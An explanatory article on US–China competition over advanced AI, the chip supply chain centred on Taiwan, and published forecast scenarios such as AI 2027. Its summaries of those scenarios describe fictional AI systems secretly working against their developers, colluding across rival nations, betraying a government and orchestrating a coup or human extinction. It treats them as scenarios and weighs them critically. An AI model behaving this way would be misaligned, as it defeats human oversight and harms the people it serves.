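# US–China rivalry over superintelligence and the role of Taiwan

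## Background: the companies, the chips and Taiwan's status

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The strongest systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force. Since breaking off formal relations with Taiwan in 1979, the United States has sold it weapons but has never promised to fight for it. The competition over AI has therefore become tied to a territorial dispute that dates from 1949.

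### Superintelligence and the companies pursuing it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Both definitions are imprecise. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, for example, describes superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in every domain, which is a stricter test. Forecasters who give different dates for its arrival may just be using different definitions.

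The US government now officially uses the word "superintelligence" much more loosely. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the word "artificial" makes intelligence fake, and *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported on 22 September that official documents would adopt the term "super intelligence". A week later Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "AI". Under the order's definitions, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* printed in full, the term covers whatever US law already classed as artificial intelligence. This includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, such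 as a film recommender. Trump gave his science adviser until 28 November 2026 to propose a new definition for Congress.

The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (2026) quotes Simon Coghlan, a lecturer in digital ethics, who objected that the term "super intelligence" exaggerates what current AI can do. But after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced that he and Trump had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When an American official now talks of leading or cooperating in "super intelligence", it is safest to assume the official means AI of any kind.

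Private companies do nearly all AI development. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual statistical survey of AI, credits industry with over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. It counts 59 notable American models that year and 35 Chinese ones, though these counts don't show which country has the best model. The leading American developers are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance. Several of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer, is important mainly because it designs China's best-known AI chips.

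### One chip, from design to data centre

Compute is the processing power available to train and run AI, and it depends mainly on how many chips a developer has and how good they are. Training a model means using enormous quantities of data to adjust its internal numbers, and running it means using it to answer requests. Both require a vast amount of simple arithmetic. An AI chip does many of these calculations at once, and a frontier project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts chips and the computing time to run them at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute was 17.1 million "H100-equivalents" at the end of 2025 and had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This unit expresses each chip's computing power as a multiple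 of that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

Nvidia, an American company, designs the Blackwell chips but leaves the manufacturing to others. It is probably the firm in the supply chain that buyers could most easily do without, because Google, Amazon and AMD design rival chips. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia accounted for only about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025, though for over 66% of the computing capacity in use. A buyer who gave up Nvidia would mostly be waiting for production capacity. Switching would not reduce dependence on Taiwan, however. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, OpenAI developed its first in-house chip, Jalapeño, with the American firm Broadcom, then turned to Taiwan's TSMC to make it.

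Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. The finest features require extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML currently makes EUV machines. A chipmaker that lost access to ASML would have to keep its existing machines running until another company developed an equivalent. The United States and several allies restrict the sale of EUV machines to China, which therefore has to make its AI chips without them.

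The printing takes place in a plant called a fab. TSMC runs fabs that make chips designed by other companies, a business known as foundry work or contract chipmaking. It makes nearly all of the world's AI chips. The main exception is Huawei's Ascend series, which comes from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States also operate advanced fabs, but the designers of leading AI chips have so far given them very little of this work.

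The most likely substitute for TSMC's plants in Taiwan is its own plants abroad. Its expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, and it is also investing in Japan and Germany. It is unclear how much the American plants can take over, and when. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a narrower goal for his administration, which is to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic plants by the same date. Taiwan's government replied in February 2026 that shifting 40% of its chip capacity to the United States was "impossible". Both governments could be right, because American plants might meet 40% of American demand without 40% of Taiwan's capacity leaving the island.

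There are two further reasons to expect chip production to move slowly from Taiwan to the United States. Haver Analytics notes that TSMC keeps its leading-edge research and pilot production in Taiwan, even as it commits to five more fabs in Arizona. The Arizona plants therefore depend on work done in Taiwan for each new generation of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations also doubts that the American plants, which face shortages of labour and water, will make a meaningful difference before the competition over AI reaches a decisive stage. Partial replacement will take years under every plan, and nobody has announced a date for full replacement.

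AI chips need a fast, specialised type of memory called high-bandwidth memory, which is the most expensive component of the finished product. Three companies make most of it: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. Epoch AI regards memory as perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025, and a Micron executive said that December that the mismatch between supply and demand was the worst he had seen in 25 years in the industry. One supplier could in principle cover for another, but suppliers that cannot fill their existing orders have little to spare if a competitor drops out. New memory plants would relieve the shortage, but the slowest step in production would still limit how fast the output of finished chips could grow.

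Memory makers ship their chips to TSMC, which joins them to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Taiwan has other packaging specialists, notably ASE and SPIL, but customers who switched to them would still rely on Taiwan. TVBS News, a Taiwanese broadcaster, reported that TSMC aimed to start production at a packaging plant in Chiayi, Taiwan, in mid-2026 and reach full output in 2028. Even in Taiwan, which has the most experience of this work, a new plant would therefore need about two years after construction to reach full output. TSMC plans to complete two packaging plants in Arizona by 2028. Until they open, processors fabricated in Arizona will still have to be packaged in Taiwan, unless another firm packages them elsewhere.

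Assemblers then combine the packaged chips with power supplies and cooling to make servers, the racked computers that fill a data centre. The major assemblers, including Foxconn, Wistron and Quanta, are also Taiwanese. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Assembly should still be one of the easier steps to relocate, because the assemblers already operate abroad. Roughly 65% of Foxconn's manufacturing is in China, with more in India, Mexico and the United States, according to Fortune (2026). Moving the work to the Chinese plants would do little to help American buyers. Fitting out an existing factory for servers should take less time than building a fab, although the 150 suppliers would also have to supply the new site.

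Most of the data centres that could house these servers are in the United States. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 there, more than ten times the number in any other country. Because data centres differ enormously in size, power capacity is often a better measure than the number of sites. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. An owner can put a data centre almost anywhere that has enough power, but has to replace the chips regularly to stay at the frontier. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

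### How much of the supply Taiwan makes

Most people quote 90% as the share of advanced chips made by TSMC or in Taiwan. The Global Taiwan Institute (2026), a think tank in Washington, and *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) both say that TSMC produces more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips. This is the company's share, and it includes chips for smartphones and many other products. The Stimson Center puts the island's share of the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at about 90%, counting those physically made there by TSMC and others. For AI in particular, the best statement is Stanford HAI's, that TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, though "leading" excludes Huawei's chips.

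Taiwan's share is lower under a broader definition of "advanced". The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and TSMC's 3-nanometre process has been in use since 2022. TrendForce, a market research firm, counted all processes of 7 nanometres and below. It put Taiwan's share at 80% in 2023 and forecast a fall to 66% in 2026 as other countries added plants (Taipei Times, 2023). The 2026 figure is an old forecast and may not match the current share. For all contract chipmaking, including older generations, the Global Taiwan Institute puts TSMC's share above 70% for 2025, and the research firm IDC forecast about 73% (Taipei Times, 2025).

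The evidence for Taiwan's share of AI server production is thinner. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin (2026), in *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*, claims it is roughly 90% of the world total, but he cites no source and has an obvious interest in a high figure. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also gives around 90%. Neither figure separates servers that Taiwanese companies build in Taiwan from those they build overseas, though a factory's location matters more than its owner's nationality in judging what a war would interrupt. Because so much of Foxconn's manufacturing is in China, the island's own share could be a good deal smaller.

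### Taiwan's status

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people. The history behind its formal name, the Republic of China, explains much of the dispute over its status. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, sets out that history. The Qing Empire, which ruled China, gained control of the island in 1683 and ceded it to Japan in 1895 after losing a war. After Japan's defeat in 1945, the Republic of China, which then governed the mainland, took over the island. Four years later the Communist Party won the Chinese civil war and founded the People's Republic of China in Beijing. The defeated government retreated to Taiwan, which the People's Republic has never governed.

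The Kuomintang (KMT), the party that had retreated to Taiwan, ruled the island under martial law until 1987. Taiwan held its first direct presidential election in 1996, and since 2000 the presidency has passed peacefully between the two main parties three times. President Lai Ching-te, of the Democratic Progressive Party, maintains that Taiwan is a sovereign country. The KMT, now in opposition, favours engagement with Beijing and remains open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland. The KMT and a smaller party together control the legislature, which in May 2026 approved $25 billion of the $40 billion that Lai's government had sought for a special defence budget.

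Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. Xi has said that his government will "strive for peaceful reunification" but will "never promise to renounce the use of force". Chinese military operations around the island have intensified since 2022.

The American position is less clear, partly by design. Until the end of 1978, Washington recognised the government in Taipei as the legal government of all China. On 1 January 1979 it switched recognition to Beijing, and it also ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. In the communiqué announcing the change, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, but does not accept it. According to a separate Council on Foreign Relations briefing, US policy is to take no position on Taiwan's sovereignty and to regard its ultimate status as undetermined.

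Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which still governs US relations with Taiwan. Under the act, the United States conducts those relations through the American Institute in Taiwan, a nonprofit corporation that does much of the work of an embassy. The act commits the United States to supply the weapons Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability" and to maintain its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island, but it does not require the president to use that capacity.

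For decades American presidents have declined to say whether they would defend Taiwan, a practice analysts call strategic ambiguity. The usual rationale is that it restrains both sides, because Beijing has to allow for American intervention and Taipei cannot count on it if declaring independence provokes a war. Critics think the practice is outdated. A Brookings Institution brief argues that Washington adopted such policies when relations with China looked like a fragile partnership, and should reconsider them in favor of greater clarity now that the two countries are hostile rivals.

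Formal US policy on Taiwan has not changed under Trump, but his remarks have diverged from it. His 2025 National Security Strategy, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service in March 2026, calls deterring a conflict over Taiwan "a priority", ideally through military superiority, and repeats that the United States "does not support" any one-sided change to the status quo. In December 2025 his administration announced $11 billion of arms sales to Taiwan, the largest package ever. During his visit to Beijing in May 2026, he told Fox News that he was holding a further $14 billion package "in abeyance" and called it "a very good negotiating chip". He added that he did not want someone to "go independent" and Americans to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war. In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that the policy had not changed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing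 the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) describes American policy after the May summit as "in flux".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi urged the United States to do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations, according to the Chinese state news agency account in The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). By Beijing's account, Trump replied that the United States "does not support" Taiwan's independence, which is Washington's long-standing wording. According to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*, Beijing has sought the stronger word "opposes", which would commit the United States to a position against independence. The $14 billion package was still stalled that week, though deliveries under earlier sales continued, and the official US stance on intervention remained ambiguous, according to Business Standard's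 *Taiwan may take backseat when Xi, Trump meet for third time* (2026). In polls over the past five years, about half of Taiwan's public expected the United States to send soldiers if China invaded, and about half did not.

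## What the scenarios describe and the premises they share

The best-known account of where this competition could lead is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story published in April 2025. It describes month by month how an American company and a Chinese one approach superintelligence, and what the two governments do about it. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. Millions of people have read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who made a video about its sequel.

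### *AI 2027* up to the summer of 2027

The story's two fictional companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent, stand for the leading American and Chinese AI developers. In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute by mid-2026, supplied by smuggled chips, older imports, and domestic chips about three years behind the best. DeepCent's models trail OpenBrain's by about six months.

China's leader has long distrusted software companies, but he decides he can't ignore AI. He orders Chinese AI companies to share their research, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The government builds them a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends over 80% of new AI chips there. Some Party members want to go further, and discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel the West's advantage in chips, but China does neither for now.

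In February 2027 Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2, an OpenBrain model that triples the speed of the company's research on algorithms. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has by then concentrated 40% of its AI compute at Tianwan and disconnected the site from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious.

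The stolen model keeps China level only briefly, because OpenBrain's next systems do most of its AI research and each improvement speeds up work on the next. By June 2027 the company is making about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every month. The rest of the plot depends on this feedback loop, usually called an intelligence explosion. A country two months behind would have little to fear at ordinary research speeds, but if those months contain several years of progress, it may face an opponent with a different class of weapon.

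By August 2027 both governments understand this. American officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead would be enough to leave an opponent blind and defenceless against cyberattack. They tighten export controls on chips and wiretap OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. In case the lead shrinks, they also plan for the government to take the data centres of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. The Pentagon plans physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. Diplomats work out what an arms control treaty might contain, but the White House would rather increase its lead than negotiate it away.

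Beijing's choices are worse. DeepCent has 10% of the world's compute, and its algorithmic research is less than half as fast as OpenBrain's, so the two-month gap will probably grow. Doves in the leadership suggest another theft. Hawks want action against Taiwan, because TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. China also proposes arms control, without success.

### Two endings, neither with a war over Taiwan

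That autumn, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4, the company's newest system, is secretly working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to vote on whether to keep using it, knowing that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story branches depending on how the committee votes.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. China falls three months behind and offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Its leader fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow his government and, after warnings from Chinese safety researchers, that China could lose control of its own systems. OpenBrain's leadership asks the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. In 2028 each country's AI warns its military about terrifying new weapons on the other side, and both countries arm rapidly. They make peace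 in 2029 by replacing their AI systems with a jointly designed one. But the American and Chinese systems have designed it to serve their own aims, and in 2030 it wipes out humanity.

The "slowdown" ending begins with a 6–4 vote the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, returns to a weaker design whose reasoning people can read, and loses its lead. To compensate, the president shuts down the AI projects of the top five trailing American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, which then has five times as much as DeepCent. By December 2027 the two companies' systems are about equally capable, but China expects to fall behind for good. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. In *AI 2027* it is already preparing to invade Taiwan. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but agree on nothing. Their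 engineers think the two countries could monitor a deal, but neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither is convinced that monitoring would catch cheating.

The president then adopts a strategy called "We win, they lose", accepting some risk of nuclear war. The treaty finally reached in July 2028 is possible only because the Chinese AI secretly betrays its government to the American AI. Around 2030 the AI systems orchestrate a bloodless coup in China, and a world government forms under obvious American control.

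Diplomacy between humans fails in both endings. Washington refuses a deal when it is ahead, and the two governments fail to reach one when neither is ahead. This is a strong political claim that doesn't follow from anything technical in the story.

China does not attack Taiwan in either ending, though its leaders discuss the idea for well over a year. This is probably because by August 2027, when the hawks press their case, an attack would take effect too late. A blockade stops deliveries of new chips, but OpenBrain makes its decisive progress within a few months, largely on chips it already has.

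### How the scenario came about, and what has changed since

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the governments and companies and decide what each would do next. More than 100 people also commented on the work. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, and it seemed the most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They admit in a note that this second ending was harder to write, and they recommend neither course.

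The forecast is much better grounded for 2025 and 2026 than for later years. Through 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, it depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and by its own estimate, progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes. The theft, the cyberattacks and the rejected treaties all fall in this less reliable period.

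Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to correct this. The year was their mode, the most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

They have also moved the dates back. The first big milestone in the scenario is an AI that outperforms the best human programmers at far lower cost, which arrives in March 2027 and leads to superintelligence by December. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median forecast for that milestone was already 2030. In July 2025 the group updated its forecasting model, which pushed the median back by another year and a half, though it still regarded 2027 as a serious possibility. In December 2025 it replaced a graph of AI progress after finding a mistake in how it had generated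 the original.

Hardware supply, at least, has kept up with the scenario. The scenario's figures for China imply a world total of about 25 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. If the real total kept growing at the rate Stanford HAI measured, it would have reached about 31 million by then. But more compute doesn't guarantee that AI research will speed up as the scenario requires, and that speedup is the part of the forecast most likely to be wrong.

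The group remains worried despite the later dates. *AI 2027* was a forecast that it hoped would prove wrong, but the sequel it published in July 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is its recommendation. In the sequel, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, a group member, as saying that the world is "currently on track for this really scary status quo". He wants the transition to take perhaps a decade rather than one year.

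### Two stories in which the chips stop coming

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* was published online as a reply to *AI 2027*, within about a week of it. It keeps most of the technical assumptions but changes the politics. A trade war causes a depression in 2025, investment in AI dries up, and by early 2026 the United States gets few chips from Taiwan. China still wants to catch up and invades Taiwan in late 2026, one or two years earlier than it had planned. The United States does not intervene, partly because it no longer imports much from the island. TSMC's engineers then destroy their own plant so that China cannot take it.

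The loss of the chip plants ruins the invader's plan along with everyone else's. Replacements will take more than four years to build, so both countries are limited to roughly the chips they already have. China pools its compute, steals American breakthroughs and produces a model better than its best human researcher, but thousands of copies of the model are too alike in their reasoning to do the work of thousands of researchers. By the end of 2027 progress is very slow. The writer half-jokingly calls this outcome optimistic, because a pause of several years gives world leaders time to negotiate limits on new chip plants.

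The plot no longer matches events, since late 2026 has arrived without an invasion and chip suppliers have been struggling to meet demand instead of looking for customers. The story also wrongly treats TSMC as a single factory. Its best idea is about American motives. Taiwan is often said to have a "silicon shield" because the world needs its chips too much to let anyone attack it. In the story, Taiwan loses this protection before the war starts because the United States has already learned to manage without it.

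Romeo Dean, who also worked on *AI 2027*, later wrote a slower scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), which moves the superhuman programmer from March 2027 to January 2033. He wrote it over three Sundays and warns that he did little research, but he calls it a very central case of what he expects. In the scenario, Beijing notices in late 2026 how far behind its chips are and triples its spending on the domestic supply chain, to about $120 billion a year. By 2031 China is mass-producing advanced chips with its own EUV machines. Dean now gives China about a 30% chance of moving that fast, down from 50%.

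The story then splits according to how quickly AI improves. In the fast version, an American company goes from the superhuman programmer to superintelligence within months, then loses control of it, and Taiwan plays no part. In the slow version, China has time to use its factories and robots, and by early 2034 it is making more AI computing power than the West. The United States now fears defeat and sabotages China with less and less caution. When China discovers the attacks, it blockades Taiwan and sabotages American companies in return. Much chip production has already moved to the United States, so the blockade cuts the American supply of new AI chips by only 40%. China gets superintelligence in mid-2035 and by the end of the year has defences that can stop nuclear missiles, and the United States surrenders.

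The two stories give different reasons for an attack on Taiwan. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, China is behind and hopes to capture chip production, while in Dean's story it is roughly level or ahead and wants to hurt an opponent that has attacked it. The stories also suggest that Taiwan matters most if AI develops at a moderate speed. A blockade would come too late to affect superintelligence if it takes only months to develop, but if it takes long enough, China may have its own advanced chips and America its own plants, so both would need Taiwan less.

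### The premises

The scenarios differ in their dates and winners, but they rely on much the same claims about the world. The main ones are these:

1. Superintelligence is decisive. China is three months behind in the race ending of *AI 2027* when its leader fears the overthrow of his government, and Dean's United States surrenders after falling only about four months behind.
2. Compute sets the pace. OpenBrain regains its lead in the slowdown ending because it has five times DeepCent's compute, and progress in the "Optimistic" story stalls when the supply of chips does. Dean accepts this only in part, since data from users and robots also limits progress in his slow version.
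3. Beijing will mobilise. It puts its best AI researchers into one national project in *AI 2027* and pours money into chipmaking in Dean's story. Whether it has in fact mobilised is disputed.
4. The side that is behind will steal, sabotage or strike. China does the stealing in *AI 2027*, but in Dean's slow version a losing United States sends smuggled drones and robots against Chinese data centres.
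5. Taiwan is the lever. Whoever wants to change the balance of compute quickly has to think about TSMC.
6. Neither side can afford to stop. The governments in *AI 2027* reject every treaty that humans propose. Dean's governments sign limits on military and biological uses of AI in 2033, and both secretly break them.

Readers can find each of the six premises likely and still think the combined story is unlikely. If the premises were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be the product of their separate chances. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and six at 70% give 12%. The table uses more varied figures, which are invented to show the arithmetic.

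| Premise | Chance judged separately | Chance if the premises above it hold |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is decisive | 60% | 60% |
| Compute sets the pace | 80% | 80% |
| Beijing will mobilise | 50% | 70% |
| The side behind will steal, sabotage or strike | 80% | 90% |
| Taiwan is the lever | 50% | 60% |
| Neither side can afford to stop | 60% | 70% |
| All six | 6% | 13% |

Each of the separate figures is at least 50%, but multiplying them gives about one chance in 17. A reader of the full story is unlikely to feel this, because each added detail makes the events easier to picture, and so easier to believe, even though it can only make the whole story less probable. The scenario in *AI 2027* also depends on much more than six general claims. For example, Agent-2 has to be worth stealing in early 2027, and the cyberattacks on Tianwan have to fail.

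Multiplying the separate probabilities gives too low a total, though, because the premises aren't independent. A Chinese leadership that believes superintelligence will be decisive has more reason to mobilise, and a government that has staked its security on the race has more reason to sabotage a rival. The right-hand column therefore gives the probability of each premise if the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these gives about one in eight, more than double the first total.

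Some of the links could have the opposite effect. If China mobilises and learns to make its own advanced chips, it may have less use for Taiwan. Fear may also make governments more willing to stop, as it does for the Chinese leader in the race ending. If the chance that neither side can risk stopping were 30% instead of 70%, the total in the right-hand column would fall to about 5%. The answer depends heavily on these links, but people who disagree about the scenarios rarely state their assumptions about the links.

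A low combined probability is also a weak reason for comfort, because it is the chance that all six premises hold, and several of the dangers need far fewer. China could steal an American model even if superintelligence never gave anyone a decisive advantage, and it could attack Taiwan over a territorial claim that is much older than AI. Critics can also make any forecast look absurd by dividing it into enough steps, since even real events consist of details that would have seemed unlikely in advance.

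Dean says that he and his colleagues test a scenario by imagining a critic who complains about its unjustified assumptions. The scenario passes if the critic can't suggest a change that would make it more plausible without making it less specific. This test is sensible, but it only compares a scenario with others of equal detail. A scenario with a probability of 1% could pass if every rival were even less likely.

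The tabletop exercises have a similar limit, because the players' moves depend on the rules and on what the organisers tell them about AI. If the organisers say that superintelligence is near and decisive, players will probably race, and 25 such games are poor evidence that real governments would. The games can still reveal choices that nobody had thought about, such as what Washington would do if it received a serious treaty offer while it was winning. Kokotajlo and colleagues claim this as the main benefit of being so concrete, and they compare it to how the US military games out a war over Taiwan.

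Scenarios can also change the behaviour they try to predict. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aren't trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but several of the premises are partly about what each government believes. If *AI 2027* convinces an official in Washington that China will resort to theft and sabotage, he has a reason to prepare attacks of his own, and an official in Beijing who learns of those preparations has a reason to do the same.

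## The case that the United States must stay ahead

Many people in American government and industry would defend the White House's choice in *AI 2027* to stay ahead instead of negotiating. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for staying ahead in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024).

### Aschenbrenner's argument

He starts with military power. Superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and he expects them to fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and lost the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks. Between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died, and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks.

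Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a country as decisive a military advantage, even over a nuclear power, as the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. Better sensors might find the submarines and mobile launchers that the other side relies on for retaliation, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He thinks even a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough. Much of the rest of his argument depends on the claim that such leads would be decisive, which the Gulf War supports only by analogy.

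He then argues that China can catch up. He compares it to Google in late 2022, which seemed far behind OpenAI until it concentrated on the problem. China can't make the most advanced chips, but he thinks its older 7-nanometre process is good enough. By his figures, manufacturing the chips is less than 12% of a data centre's cost, so tripling it would add less than a quarter to the total. He expects electricity to be the tighter limit on the largest projects, and in the previous decade China had built roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

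American companies should still have better algorithms, which he thinks could be as useful as having ten or even a hundred times as much compute. But he considers their security so poor that China could steal the main ideas, which one person could explain in an hour's phone call. China could also steal a finished model and use it to start its own intelligence explosion. His most urgent recommendation is therefore to lock down the American laboratories.

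Aschenbrenner also cares who wins because he thinks a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power. Robotic soldiers and police would not mutiny, and AI could check every citizen for disloyalty. He says he supports democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and wants a society that can correct its mistakes.

He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". The arms control agreements of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. A limit on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which a small secret programme could give the side that cheated an overwhelming advantage. He would have the United States offer China a deal only when it was clear that the United States would win. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return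 would accept rules on safety and on the spread of weapons.

### Amodei's two worlds

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones in some respects. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and some people concluded that American export controls on chips had failed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls were now even more important. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he had a commercial interest in the question.

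Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of any given ability was falling about fourfold each year, so a cheap model was to be expected, whichever company made it. Companies spend the savings on training smarter models, so their need for chips doesn't fall. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips. He argued that smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

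The controls would therefore determine whether China got the millions of chips it needed to become a second AI superpower. Amodei doubted that two superpowers would stay balanced, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses and already had a large industrial base. If China didn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. That lead might become lasting, because AI can help build better AI. He said the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China should still share in AI's medical and economic benefits.

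Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about what holds China back. If Aschenbrenner is right that 7-nanometre chips are enough, export controls will delay China only a little, and the American lead depends almost entirely on preventing theft. Anthropic's latest statement of the case, *2028* (2026), supports Amodei. It estimates that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet it puts American models "at least several months" ahead, a small gap that it attributes to smuggling, the use of foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Aschenbrenner may have underestimated how much a lack of chips would hold China back, but he was right to worry about China copying American work.

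Anthropic thinks better enforcement could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It is wary of the word "race" because there may be no point at which one side has won for good. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* criticizes Amodei's argument. It prefers an American AI dystopia to a Chinese one, but doesn't accept that these are the only choices.

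### What a lead could buy

A US lead may also appeal to people whose main fear is losing control of AI, because it could allow time for safety work. Amodei told the podcast ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, he said, both would have good reason to keep going. Aschenbrenner likewise imagines a six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

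Suppose American developers find signs of deception in a new system and stop for four months to investigate, while Chinese developers continue at their usual speed. The table shows the United States' position relative to China after this pause, with the six-month delay for comparison.

| American lead before the pause | After 4 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 20 months ahead | 18 months ahead |
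| 12 months | 8 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| 6 months | 2 months ahead | Level |
| 2 months | 2 months behind | 4 months behind |

With a year's lead, the United States could easily take the four-month pause and stay ahead. With a two-month lead, the pause would put China ahead, and a president who believes that superintelligence is decisive would probably refuse it. With an estimated lead of six months, the pause is risky because nobody knows the lead exactly. If the true figure is three months, the pause would leave the United States a month behind. A cautious government might insist on keeping a three-month lead. It could then pause for nine months if it led by twelve, three months if it led by six, and not at all if it led by two.

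The subtraction is also accurate only if a pause doesn't affect China's progress. Chinese developers who depend on copying American models would have less to copy, and if they slowed to half speed, a four-month pause would shorten the lead by only two months. But if China stole the paused model, the lead would disappear, however long it was. Calendar months are also a misleading measure if AI research speeds up as it does in *AI 2027*, because a month's pause then gives up the most progress at the stage when pausing would be most useful.

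The United States can gain a lead by speeding up or by slowing China down, and Amodei pointed out that speeding up leaves less time to be careful. A country that gains four months by skipping four months of safety work, then pauses for four months to do it, has only delayed that work. The delay might still be worthwhile if researchers learn more from studying the more dangerous system directly. Amodei prefers export controls because they could widen the gap without American developers having to hurry.

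A close race may weaken safety work even if nobody is considering a pause. Anthropic expects that companies under pressure will release models sooner and that governments will avoid rules that might slow them down. An editorial carried by Hindustan Times in November 2026 likewise argues that America will find it harder to slow AI research the closer China gets.

### The US government's version

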